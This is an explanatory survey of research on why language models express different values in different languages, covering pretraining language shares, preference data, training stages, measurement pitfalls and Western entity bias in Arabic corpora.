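# How English-Dominant Pretraining, Translated Preference Data and Annotator Demographics Shape Cross-Lingual Values

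## What cross-lingual values are and where training can change them

*Cross-lingual values* are the values that a large language model's answers express, compared from one language to another. Developers first train a model to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Most widely used models can do this in dozens of languages. When a question concerns values, such as whether a country should take in more immigrants or whether grown children owe their parents obedience, the answer may change with the language of the question. It may also stay the same in every language, even though the speakers of those languages disagree with one another. Researchers are interested in cross-lingual values partly because English plays such a large part in how these models are made, from the text that developers collect to the people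 they hire to judge answers.

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) defines a prompt as value-laden if it calls for a normative judgement and not merely a fact. For example, asking whether to stop immigration is value-laden, while asking for the current immigration rate is not. An answer to a value-laden prompt takes a stance by supporting the thing in question, opposing it or staying neutral. A model's *stance distribution* on a topic is the average of the probabilities of these stances over many prompts on that topic and several answers to each. An expressed value in this sense is a regularity in the model's answers and does not require the model to believe anything.

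Such regularities do not always hold across languages. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) describes a dilemma in which wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend, a recovering addict, unless she takes a paternity test. One model condemned the ultimatum in English but sided with the parents in Chinese.

### Consistency and local fit

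Whether that is a fault depends on what one wants from the model. *Cross-lingual consistency* is how far a model expresses the same values in different languages. *Local fit* is how closely the values it expresses in a language match those that the language's speakers report. Readers can easily confuse the two, and assume that any difference between languages is adaptation to local values or that any uniform answer is a good one.

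Suppose a model answers questions on some topic in both English and Hindi, and Hindi speakers have answered the same questions in a survey.

| Invented figures | Support | Neutral | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answers in English | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Model's answers in Hindi | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Hindi speakers | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

One simple measure of the distance between two rows is half the sum of their absolute differences. It gives the share of probability that would have to move to turn one row into the other, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The model's inconsistency is the distance between its English and Hindi answers, (0.20 + 0.10 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.20. Its misfit is the distance between its Hindi answers and those of Hindi speakers, (0.10 + 0.10 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.20. Its English answers are further from the Hindi speakers' answers, at (0.30 + 0 + 0.30) / 2 =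 0.30.

So the model has moved some way towards Hindi speakers, but we could not have learned this from the distance between its English and Hindi answers alone. Hindi answers at 0.80/0.20/0.00 would also lie 0.20 from the English ones, but 0.50 from the speakers' answers. If a developer made the model perfectly consistent by giving Hindi users the English distribution, inconsistency would fall to zero and misfit would rise to 0.30. Matching the speakers exactly would instead eliminate misfit but raise inconsistency to 0.30.

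No model can be perfectly consistent across languages and also perfectly fit two populations that disagree. Distances of this kind obey the triangle inequality, so if English speakers and Hindi speakers are a distance D apart, the model's misfit in English, its misfit in Hindi and its inconsistency between the two languages must add up to at least D. Measurement cannot settle whether consistency or fit should take priority. Li and colleagues call consistency a safety requirement in some settings and local adaptation the aim in others.

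### The stages of training

Training begins with *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large corpus. This produces a *base model*, which continues text but has not yet been trained to follow instructions. The mix of languages in the corpus determines whose arguments about a topic appear in the training data, and how often. If the English share is high, a model could learn Hindi grammar from Hindi text but still learn about topics such as divorce mostly from English-language writers.

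The next stage is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which developers train the model on instructions paired with good answers to make those answers more probable. If the answers lean a certain way on immigration, the model will learn that lean along with their format and politeness. Answers machine-translated from English could lead the model to express an English-language outlook in fluent Hindi. Bhatia and colleagues found that SFT generally sets a model's stances and that later training rarely changes them.

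Developers then gather *preference data*. An annotator, usually a person, sees a prompt x with two answers and marks one as preferred (y⁺) and the other as rejected (y⁻). The annotator's values can enter the data this way, but only if the two answers differ in the values they express. If both answers favour a carbon tax and the annotator picks the clearer one, the pair teaches clarity. Bhatia and colleagues call the difference in stance between preferred and rejected answers the *value gap*. When preference data is translated, a judgement about two English answers can be reused for their Hindi versions, which no Hindi speaker has compared.

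A *reward model* turns these pairs into a scoring rule. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number r(x, y). Its training rests on the Bradley-Terry formula, which makes the probability that y⁺ beats y⁻ depend only on the difference between their scores:

P(y⁺ beats y⁻ | x) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ),  where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of two points gives about 0.88. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change this probability. In multilingual training, both answers in a pair normally share a prompt and a language, so the formula doesn't tie the scores of Hindi answers to those of English ones. If the pairs are mostly English, the scores of Hindi answers depend on how the reward model generalizes, and so partly on its base model.

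The last stage, *preference optimization*, trains the language model itself towards preferred answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm raises the expected score minus a penalty for drifting away from a fixed reference model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model and learns straight from the pairs. With π for the model in training, π₀ for the reference model and β for a constant that sets the weight of departures from it, the DPO loss is

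L = −E[ log σ( β log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − β log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ) ]

Each inner logarithm measures how much more or less probable an answer has become since training began. At the start both are zero, so σ is one half. The loss falls as the preferred answer's logarithm rises relative to the rejected answer's. The loss treats fluency, length and stance the same way. Training on English pairs can also change Hindi answers, because the same parameters produce both.

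In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) tried to use this sequence of training stages to locate the source of a model's values. Danish and Dutch are each spoken mainly in one country. If a model's values come from the pretraining corpus, its answers in Danish should resemble Danish opinion. If they come from later training, which is mostly in English, its answers should resemble American opinion. Of six models from the Gemma and GPT families, five were closer to American than to local values in Dutch, three in Danish and none in Portuguese. Neither predicted pattern appeared, and comparing finished models could hardly have isolated the effect of one stage anyway, since each model had already gone through all of them.

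### How researchers measure expressed values

Researchers usually measure local fit with the World Values Survey, a long-running programme that asks people in many countries about politics, religion, family and morals. They put its questions to a model and compare the model's answers with those of the respondents. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) does this for GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, with 101 questions in thirteen pairings of language and country. It pairs Arabic with Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, and Spanish with Argentina, Colombia and Mexico. Speaking of "the values of Arabic speakers" means averaging over countries like these.

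Users rarely ask chatbots multiple-choice questions, so other researchers let the model write freely and classify its answers. Bhatia and colleagues sampled five answers to each of 550 questions and had GPT-4o estimate the probability that each answer was supportive, opposed or neutral. Two of the authors checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92% of them. Rystrøm and colleagues used a less direct method. They asked models to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic, without naming a country, so that only the language of the prompt indicated the culture. They then correlated the share of imagined supporters with the share in the real survey, and the best correlations were only about 0.4. Doing well on this test shows that a model can predict opinions, which may not be the same as expressing them.

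### What can look like a difference in values

Answers can differ between languages even when values do not, most obviously because the questions are worded differently. Even official survey questionnaires do not match perfectly across languages. Native speakers who compared versions for *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) reported various inaccuracies in the Vietnamese translation and 20 discrepancies in the version for China, 18 of them missing items. If Vietnamese and English-speaking respondents answered slightly different questions, part of any gap between them comes from the translation.

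Weak command of a language can have a similar effect. A model that only partly understands a dilemma in Swahili may choose answers near the middle of the scale, or whichever option comes first, and this will look like moderation. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) reports that models predicted people's choices in moral dilemmas more accurately in English than in other languages, while the links between the models' decisions and each community's values were sparse and inconsistent. Some measures of consistency concern knowledge, so a large gap on them does not show a difference in values. *MMA-ASIA* (2025), for example, measures how often a model gives the same answer, right or wrong, to equivalent questions about Asian cultures. For Mongolian culture, Claude's answers in Mongolian and English agreed in 65.2% of cases, and agreement for open models stayed below 50%.

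Models' survey answers can also shift when only the question format changes. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models from 2024 and early 2025 the same survey questions with the answer options in rising or falling order, and asked for either a number or the full text of an option. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the fifteen countries in the survey data. A researcher who changed language and format together could therefore have mistaken an effect of format for a cultural difference.

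Newer work suggests that sensitivity to wording is largely a problem with questionnaires. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), rewording the prompt produced an average variation of 9.3% on a standard questionnaire about personal values, compared with 2.5% when models had to decide what to do in a scenario. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that scores for fit with national opinion remained strongly correlated when the prompt format changed, so individual answers can vary while the broader pattern stays similar. Still, because every translation is also a rewording, a difference between Hindi and English should be called a difference in values only if it exceeds the difference between two English wordings.

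Li and colleagues gave models everyday moral conflicts from an American-dominated online forum and from a Chinese collection, and separately varied the language of the story and the language in which the model had to reason. Across nine models, changing the reasoning language shifted the share of condemning verdicts by about 7 percentage points, and changing the story language shifted it by about 3.5. The ratio stayed near two to one when the team replaced its translations of the forum stories with Google Translate's, so the original translator is unlikely to have produced the result.

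### How large the differences are

Studies from 2026 leave little doubt that differences between languages exist. Their size varies a great deal with the model and with the measure.

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Values, Different Languages?*, tested what they call Chinese Social Values: twelve values, among them harmony, patriotism, the rule of law and integrity. They had a model write dilemmas on topics from the newspaper *People's Daily*, each with one option that upholds a value and another that sacrifices it, and had the set translated from Chinese into five languages, with one graduate reviewer proofreading each translation. The models under test then rated from 0 to 4 how closely the value-upholding option resembled their own choice. For four of the six languages the paper gives average scores, apparently rescaled to 100:

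| Model | Chinese | English | Japanese | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 89.0 | 93.7 | 90.2 | 89.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.0 | 89.0 | 91.8 | 87.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.5 | 88.5 | 87.0 | 81.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.6 | 88.1 | 79.6 | 91.4 |

Three of the models vary by four to seven points. Mistral-7B varies by almost 28, and it supports Chinese values least when it answers in Chinese. In one dilemma, about a county that could build resorts that would harm wildlife, it rated the same pro-development option 0 in Chinese, 2 in English, 3 in Japanese and 4 in Russian. Xu and colleagues picked that case for its contrast, and they note that Mistral-7B was trained mainly on English text, so poor Chinese may account for part of the gap. The high scores elsewhere are also weak evidence of distinctively Chinese values, because the options that sacrifice a value stand for things like nepotism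 and trading money for power, which people without those values can also reject.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters more than the language for a technique that steers models towards the twelve values by altering their internal activations. Without steering, the two matter about equally. Averaged over all pairs in the table, changing the language moves a model's score by 5.9 points, and changing the model within one language moves it by 6.9. The results also depend on the measure. Qwen3-8B's scores span 4.7 points on the rating scale, but its average probability of picking the value-upholding option stays between 61.7% and 62.7% in all four languages. (The table with these probabilities is captioned as showing the rating scale, but its gains match those the text reports for the probability.) None of these figures is compared with a survey of speakers, so they measure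 only consistency.

*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence that the choice of model matters more than the language. The researchers collected 281 statements from the debating website Kialo and asked GPT-4.1, Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5, in English and in Chinese, whether they agreed. They scored each answer from −2 to +2 on one or more of the six dimensions that the psychologist Geert Hofstede used to compare national cultures, such as acceptance of unequal power or long-term orientation. The average score on a dimension changed by a mean of 0.17 when they switched the language and 0.32 when they switched the model. They single out four of the 24 comparisons between languages as statistically significant, including GPT-4.1's rise in long-term orientation from 0.18 in English to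 0.64 in Chinese.

Negru and colleagues also claim that models reflect the values of the country that built them, but the evidence for this is weaker. For that comparison, they prompted the American models in English and the Chinese models in Chinese, and kept only the statements on which the two groups disagreed, which was bound to increase the contrast. On the full set of statements, DeepSeek is close to the American models in its low acceptance of unequal power. No Chinese speaker checked the machine-translated statements. The finding that language has a small effect is better supported, but only 24 statements measured long-term orientation, so a non-significant difference there is weak evidence of no difference.

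Average verdicts can also change little while many individual verdicts flip. In the study by Li and colleagues, most models' averages moved by single digits, yet the share of dilemmas on which the verdict flipped reached 16% to 37%, depending on the model. Changing the language of the story flipped about as many verdicts as changing the language of the reasoning, and more in several models, so its flips must have cancelled out more. The averages moved mostly because models were more lenient when they reasoned in Chinese. The ranking of moral considerations such as harm, loyalty and fairness by their weight in the verdict hardly changed, with a mean rank correlation of 0.88 between language conditions. Li and colleagues interpret this as a shift in severity rather than priorities. They acknowledge that Chinese rationales were about a quarter as long, and that shorter rationales tended to come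 with lenient verdicts.

In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) wrote 20 ordinary requests for advice and put them to five open models in six languages. The requests covered subjects such as health, business and education and contained no cultural cues. A judge model rated the answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew below those in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. To check whether the judge was biased against Hindi, Jain and Chopra translated sample answers in both directions. English answers translated into Hindi still scored higher than Hindi answers translated into English. When all answers were translated into English, the judge could also match most of them to the culture associated with their original language. On factual questions about 29 regions, the accuracy of one model, Qwen3-14B, changed significantly with the language, but not when random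 strings were appended to the questions. These tests covered quality, cultural context and knowledge. Jain and Chopra did not test whether advice set in an Indian context still carries, for example, an American view of what a daughter owes her parents.

*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* reports that changing the language of the prompt can significantly improve the match with opinion in the corresponding country. This is compatible with the small language effects in the debate statements, because a model's answers can move modestly towards local opinion and still remain far from it, as the Hindi answers did in the invented example.

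None of these experiments can show which stage of training is responsible. Jain and Chopra come closest, with two models that other developers had fine-tuned from the same Mistral model. Sarvam-m, tailored to India, did better in Hindi, and Magistral did better in Chinese and Portuguese, so later training can affect answer quality differently in different languages. Negru and colleagues suspect that later training also instils the values, because nobody is likely to have deliberately manipulated web-scale pretraining data. They did not test this, and their reasoning is incomplete because a corpus can lean towards one culture unintentionally, through the languages in which most of the web is written.

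## Language shares in the pretraining data of open-weight models

The web is much less English than most of the corpora that developers build from it. Much of their raw material comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit that has archived web pages since 2008 and gives the archive away. According to a Mozilla Foundation study cited by Common Crawl, at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of this archive. Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, report that about 40% of the archive's documents are in English, and found 43.0% in their own sample of 100,000 longer documents. English makes up 89.7% of the pretraining data for Llama 2, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) that Meta released in 2023.

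Such percentages depend on what is counted. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* counts sites, and puts English at 49.5% in August 2026, far ahead of Spanish at 6.0% and German at 5.9%. A site with three pages counts the same as one with three million. Common Crawl counts pages and assigns each to its main language. Shares of tokens would differ again, because documents vary in length and tokenizers often split words of less common languages into more pieces. Common Crawl also isn't a neutral sample of the web; Common Crawl (2024) acknowledged that its data had always leaned towards English, and began asking speakers of other languages to suggest sites.

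### What developers disclose

Few developers have published a breakdown like Meta's. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, cite English shares of about 92.65% of words for GPT-3 and nearly 90% for Claude 2. Meta's 2024 report on the Llama 3 family is less detailed than its predecessor, giving only a multilingual share of about 8% of tokens. Takase and Honda note that the technical reports on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Google's Gemma 3 contain no detailed language statistics. The makers of OLMo, an American model, and LLM-jp, a Japanese one, released the corpora themselves, so anyone can measure the language shares.

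Swiss universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre released Apertus in 2025 as a deliberately multilingual model. Its developers report training it on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages, with about 40% of the data non-English. That leaves up to 60% for English, so even this corpus probably has a larger English share than Common Crawl.

In corpora of this size, a tiny share can still be a large amount of text. A language with 0.1% of a 15-trillion-token corpus has 15 billion tokens, about three and a half times the size of English Wikipedia, which Nayeem and Rafiei put at 4.3 billion tokens. But if English makes up 90% of the same corpus, there are still 900 English tokens for every one in the smaller language.

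### Estimating a language mix from a model's output

When developers haven't published the language mix of their training data, Takase and Honda estimate it from the text a base model generates without a prompt. A base model learns the probability of each next token, and multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole text. If the model has learned them well, its unprompted texts should contain each language in roughly the same proportion as its training data.

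Takase and Honda give the model only the token that marks the start of a text. The model then draws each next token at random from its own probabilities, without the usual settings that favour likely tokens, until it has generated 1,000 tokens. They repeat this 100,000 times, identify the language of each sequence with a program called fastText, and use each language's share of the sequences to estimate its share of the corpus. The sampling error is small. The standard error of an estimated share p is √(p(1 − p) / 100,000), or 0.01 percentage points for a language at 0.1%. A more serious concern is that a model might not reproduce its training mix faithfully.

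To test this, they compared their estimate for Llama 2 with Meta's published breakdown, using Kendall's rank correlation:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The coefficient was 0.77 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 0.80 for the 13-billion-parameter version, so, ignoring ties, both lists ranked the same language higher in roughly nine of ten pairs of languages. It was 0.71 for OLMo and just over 0.6 for two LLM-jp models. Two runs of the larger Llama 2 model with different random seeds gave 0.70 and 0.71, which suggests that the coefficient is uncertain by about 0.1. It fell to about 0.6 for fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, so Takase and Honda use only base models.

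A rank correlation compares only the order of the languages, so an estimate of 60% English for Llama 2 could have scored just as well, provided English still came first. Meta's figure for Llama 3 allows a rough check on the size of the shares. It implies about 8% multilingual text, and the non-English shares in the estimate for Llama 3.1 add up to 7.7%.

The table gives the percentages for five of the languages. The Common Crawl figures come from the sample of documents, the Llama 2 figures come from Meta, and the rest are estimates from generated text.

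| | English | Chinese | Japanese | Russian | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 43.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 9.8 | 5.1 |
| Llama 2 | 89.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 92.3 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 77.7 | 16.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 3 | 73.4 | 22.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Gemma 3 | 74.9 | 3.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 6.2 |
| LLM-jp-3 | 63.4 | 0.1 | 36.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Sarashina2.2 | 73.7 | 2.0 | 21.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

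All of these models date from 2023 to 2025, and English makes up a clear majority of the pretraining data in each, including the two built in Japan. Qwen's lower English share is mostly offset by a larger Chinese share, and in Qwen 3 the two languages together make up 96.2%. Russian is the second most common language in Common Crawl, but it makes up no more than 1.3% of any model's data here. Languages outside the ten most common on the web, such as Arabic, Hindi and Swahili, together make up 15.3% of Common Crawl, but 7.5% of the estimated mix for Gemma 3, 1.7% for Llama 3.1 and 1.0% for Qwen 3.

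The figures for small languages are the least reliable, because they depend on software that guesses the language of a text. *CommonLID* (2026), a test set of web text in 109 languages labeled by human annotators, shows that such software still performs poorly for many languages, especially on messy web pages. Even a low error rate on English text can greatly inflate a small language's measured share. If English makes up 90% of a corpus and another language makes up 0.1%, and the software mistakes one English document in 200 for that language, the mislabeled English comes to 0.45% of the corpus, more than four times the language's real share.

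### More Japanese text and more knowledge of Japan

Takase and Honda used their estimates to study the effect of additional text in a language. They chose Japanese because several teams have further pretrained models such as Llama or Qwen on mostly Japanese text, a process called *continual pretraining*. Others have trained models from scratch on corpora rich in Japanese. Takase and Honda measured each model's training compute as its number of parameters times its number of training tokens, once with all tokens and once with only Japanese tokens. They compared both measures with the models' average scores on three sets of questions about Japan.

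The scores rose with the logarithm of the compute spent on Japanese, C:

score ≈ a + b log C

On this line, every doubling of C adds about the same number of points. The line accounts for a little over half of the variation between models (R² = 0.57). Scores on maths problems and exam questions translated from English into Japanese followed total compute instead (R² = 0.60). A model can apparently learn to solve maths problems from text in any language and then solve them in Japanese, but it learns about Japan mainly from Japanese text.

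Qwen2.5-32B was trained on an estimated 144 billion Japanese tokens, and Sarashina2.2-3B, with about a tenth as many parameters, on an estimated 2,339 billion. By Takase and Honda's definition of compute, training Qwen took about 17 times as much in total but only two-thirds as much on Japanese. On the three sets of questions about Japan, the fine-tuned version of Qwen averages 53.7 and the fine-tuned version of Sarashina averages 67.4. Continual pretraining can close much of such a gap. After training on 210 billion more Japanese tokens, a version of Llama 3.1 rose from 27.5 to 65.5 on one of the three sets. Another team's model, trained on only 18 billion more Japanese tokens, improved on one set and got slightly worse on the other two.

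The evidence is weaker than the formula suggests. Takase and Honda don't report an R² for cultural scores against total compute, so it is unclear how much better compute spent on Japanese text predicts those scores. Different teams also built the models and fine-tuned them in different ways, and the Japanese token counts are partly estimates.

More importantly, these tests measure knowledge, using questions that have correct answers. A model may correctly describe what a traditional family in Japan expects of an eldest son and still advise him to ignore it. The comparison included no requests for advice or opinions, so it does not show whether local fit also grows with the amount of Japanese text.

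### A controlled test with eight second languages

*Double Trouble* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) is the closest thing to a controlled test of the language mix. Mukherjee and colleagues trained 40 small models to test whether learning a second language changes how a model represents English concepts. Each model had 310 million parameters and the same architecture, tokenizer and training recipe. Some learned only English, while the others learned English and one of Chinese, French, Persian, Dutch, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Indonesian or German.

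A model represents each word as a long list of numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in space. Two separately trained models arrange these points differently, so the researchers first used 3,000 common English words to rotate one model's space to match the other's as closely as possible. Then they measured where 1,000 other English concepts fell along 50 contrasts, such as the line from "red" to "white". In a hypothetical example, if one model puts "wedding dress" at 0.8 on that line and another puts it at 0.3, they disagree by 0.5. The disagreement D between two models on a contrast is the average of these differences over all 1,000 concepts.

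Two English-only models also disagree somewhat if they start from different random numbers, known as seeds. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore subtract this ordinary variation:

ΔD = D(English-only, bilingual) − average D(English-only, English-only with another seed)

A positive ΔD means the bilingual model differs from the English-only one by more than chance would normally produce. ΔD was positive in all 32 comparisons, four for each of the eight languages. The gap was already present at the first checkpoint, a sixth of the way through training. It was close to zero in the representations of single tokens at the model's input. On average, it was largest in the middle layers, where the model has combined words with their context.

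A bilingual model must either train for longer than an English-only model or see less English. Mukherjee and colleagues ran the comparison both ways. When both models got the same amount of English, and the bilingual model trained for twice as long, the median ΔD was 0.16 with identical English documents and 0.18 with separate ones. When both trained equally long, and the bilingual model saw half as much English, the medians were 0.53 and 0.32. Because the difference appears in both cases, neither longer training nor less English can fully explain both results. However, none of the four comparisons measures how far an English-only model's concepts move if it trains for twice as long, so how much of the difference is due to the second language remains uncertain. Each bilingual condition also had only one run, so the results for individual languages are less certain than the overall pattern.

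Some of the contrasts concern values, but a word's position on them shows only how closely the model associates it with each side. Ten belong to a group called values and norms, which includes individualism against collectivism, and others set sacred against secular or democracy against monarchy. If "divorce" moved towards "secular" in a bilingual model, the model would connect the two ideas more closely, but its attitude to divorce might not have changed, or might have changed in either direction. Mukherjee and colleagues wrote the contrasts themselves and warn against treating them as scores for a culture. They also stress that they measured internal representations and don't know whether the models' answers would change.

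The experiment shows that training on a second language can alter associations within English, which is one way a corpus could shape values without the language of the answer revealing it. It can't show how much the effect depends on the English share, because every bilingual model split its training evenly between the two languages. Each bilingual model also trained on only about 100 million tokens, while a corpus of 15 trillion tokens is 150,000 times as large.

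### Which English dominates

A corpus that is 90% English still contains writing by many peoples who disagree with one another. Nayeem and Rafiei tried to measure how much of the English in six public pretraining corpora is American. They compiled 1,813 pairs of words or spellings that differ between American and British English and counted both forms in the corpora. The American share of a pair is its American count divided by the sum of the two counts.

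American forms were more common than British ones in all six corpora. They accounted for 73% of spellings in Wikipedia and 87% in a collection of books, with the other corpora in between, and for 61% to 75% of vocabulary differences. Because a list of words can miss other regional habits, Nayeem and Rafiei also checked how often short phrases appear in American and British books. This method correctly identified the origin of 93% of 1,500 news passages from *HuffPost* and the BBC. It classified between 72% and 80% of the text in the corpora as American.

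They then counted the same pairs of words in 21 public datasets for later training. American forms were more common in all 21 and made up 76% of nearly 29 million occurrences. The share was also 76% in instruction-tuning data, and 81% in data for preferences, reward models and safety. Later training thus reinforces the American lean of the corpus, at least in wording.

Nayeem and Rafiei test whether British and American forms are equally common, though there is little reason to expect this. The United States has about five times as many people as Britain, but schools, courts and newspapers in India, Nigeria and Australia largely follow British conventions, so far more people use British forms than live in Britain. An Indian writer may also use American spelling because a word processor suggests it. The counts therefore give only a rough idea of who wrote the text.

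For spelling, at least, a preference can be traced from the corpus to the answer. Ten models all assigned higher probability to American forms than to British ones in the same sentences. Models also mostly wrote American English unless the prompt asked for British English, and even then some American forms remained. Nayeem and Rafiei suggest that dominant sources may carry cultural conventions and perspectives along with their spelling. This is plausible, since a page that uses the spelling "color" is more likely to take American views of guns or health insurance for granted, but their audit did not measure views.

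### From language shares to values

Rystrøm and colleagues compared models with survey respondents in Danish, Dutch and Portuguese. They found no consistent relationship between how well a model handles a language and how well its answers fit the speakers' values. Fit improved with language ability among Google's Gemma models but not among OpenAI's models. More Hindi in the pretraining corpus may well make a model more fluent in Hindi, but fluency alone evidently doesn't guarantee that its answers will reflect Hindi speakers' values rather than American ones.

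This result doesn't rule out the corpus as a cause, because a model could write perfect Danish and still have learned its arguments about taxation mostly from American pages. Testing this would require varying the language mix while holding everything else constant.

Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the language mix but measured performance, not values. They trained models with 1.1 and 3 billion parameters on text in 30 languages, with English making up anywhere from 0% to 100% of tokens. In one series they fixed the total at 100 billion tokens, so each additional English token replaced one in another language. The smaller model's predictions in the other languages held steady until English reached about 40%, then got worse. In a second series they kept 90 billion tokens in the other languages and added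 English text on top, and the English share could rise to 60% with almost no effect on performance in those languages. Performance in a language seems to fall when the training data contains less text in that language, while a large English share does little harm if enough of that text remains.

Foroutan and colleagues also found little support for the reverse worry, that adding languages weakens a model's English. They kept English at 40 billion of 100 billion tokens and raised the number of languages from 25 to 400. When the languages kept their natural proportions, the model's English loss (its average error in predicting English text) was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. When the researchers gave small languages more than their natural share, the loss rose slightly, from 2.675 to 2.707, and English benchmark scores fell by about one point, which is within the margin of error. At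 least for models of this size, English performance is a weak reason for leaving other languages out.

Values may not follow the same rule. Foroutan and colleagues found that English text helps with other languages, and that for a group of Slavic languages it helped about as much as Russian did, as long as it made up no more than half the corpus. If skills carry over from English to Ukrainian, attitudes may too. Adding English text could then change a model's stance in Ukrainian even if the amount of Ukrainian stays the same and the model's Ukrainian gets no worse. No one has yet shown that this happens. The order of languages in training seems to matter less, at least for performance. Models trained only on English for the first quarter of training ended up with about the same loss in other languages as models trained on all languages from the start.

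The language mix may also affect values indirectly, through the language a model reasons in. In Takase and Honda's maths tests, Llama 3.1 did best across languages when it reasoned in English, and an LLM-jp model did best when it reasoned in Japanese. Developers whose models are trained on English-heavy corpora therefore have a reason to let the models reason in English whatever the user's language. Li and colleagues found that the reasoning language affects moral verdicts, so a choice made for accuracy could also change how severely a model judges people.

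A direct test would repeat Foroutan and colleagues' second series with a fixed amount of Ukrainian and increasing amounts of English, then compare the base models' answers to value questions with those of Ukrainian survey respondents. The test would still treat all text in a language as alike. An Arabic page about American celebrities counts towards the Arabic share, for example, and Arabic corpora do contain such Western material.

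## What Arabic pretraining text contains

Researchers have looked for Western material in Arabic corpora mostly by tracking *entities*, meaning cities, dishes, first names, football clubs and other things recognizably tied to one culture. Entities indicate a corpus's topics much better than its writers' views on divorce or elections, so a bias towards Western entities is not enough to show a bias towards Western moral or political values.

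### Western names in Arab settings

In *Having Beer after Prayer?*, Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023) collected 20,368 Arab and Western entities, along with 628 sentences from Arabic tweets. Each sentence has a blank where the writer had named an entity. In 250 sentences, only an Arab entity suits the context. For example, one writer boasts of their Arab cooking before naming the dish they made. The other 378 sentences are neutral between Arab and Western entities.

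Their *Cultural Bias Score* compares every Arab entity with every Western entity of the same type in the same blank. For a sentence t, N Arab entities a and M Western entities b, it is

CBS = (number of pairs with P(b | t) > P(a | t)) / (N × M)

where P is the probability that the model gives to an entity in the blank. Suppose a sentence mentions Arab friends having a drink after evening prayers, and a model gives 0.020 to jallab (a date syrup drink), 0.005 to sahlab (a hot milk drink), 0.010 to whisky and 0.001 to cider. Whisky beats sahlab, and the Western drink loses the other three comparisons, so the score is 25%. A model that always respected the Arab context would score close to 0%.

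The sixteen models in the study, including GPT-4, averaged roughly 40% to 60% on the sentences with an Arab context. The several models trained only on Arabic generally scored lower than multilingual models but still far above zero. A score of 50% means that a model favors the Western entity in half of the comparisons, which is no preference, though Naous and colleagues conclude that models prefer Western entities. More strikingly, scores were about the same on neutral sentences, so the cues that should have ruled Western entities out had little effect. Showing the models a few Arab examples first helped most of them, while adding the tag "Arab" made little difference.

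Another experiment in the same study comes closer to measuring attitudes. Models wrote Arabic stories about characters with Arab or Western names. The Arab characters were more often poor and traditional, and many stories about them opened with a birth into "a poor and modest family". This stereotype matters in its own right, but a model that reproduces it could still give either liberal or conservative advice on marriage.

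### Six Arabic corpora compared

To find out whether the training text was responsible, Naous and colleagues trained a very simple model on each of six Arabic corpora. A *4-gram model* predicts a word from the three words before it, using nothing but counts:

P(w₄ | w₁ w₂ w₃) = count(w₁ w₂ w₃ w₄) / count(w₁ w₂ w₃)

Such a model has no later training and hardly generalizes, so its preferences come almost directly from the corpus. The model trained on Arabic Wikipedia had the highest Cultural Bias Score, followed by those trained on international news and on text from Common Crawl. The models trained on two collections of local news and on a collection of 60 million tweets had the lowest scores. Naous and colleagues attribute Wikipedia's high score to its large number of Arabic articles about Western subjects.

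The ranking has some weaknesses. The test sentences came from Twitter, so a model trained on tweets had probably seen more sentences like them. The formula also counts a tie as a win for the Arab entity, and a model based on raw counts gives zero to any sequence it has never seen, so a small corpus could score low because it contained neither name. Small size can hardly explain Wikipedia's high score, though. *Leveraging Corpus Metadata to Detect Template-based Translation* (Alshahrani, Haroon and colleagues, 2024) counts about 265 million words in Arabic Wikipedia, while one of the local news collections has 1.5 billion.

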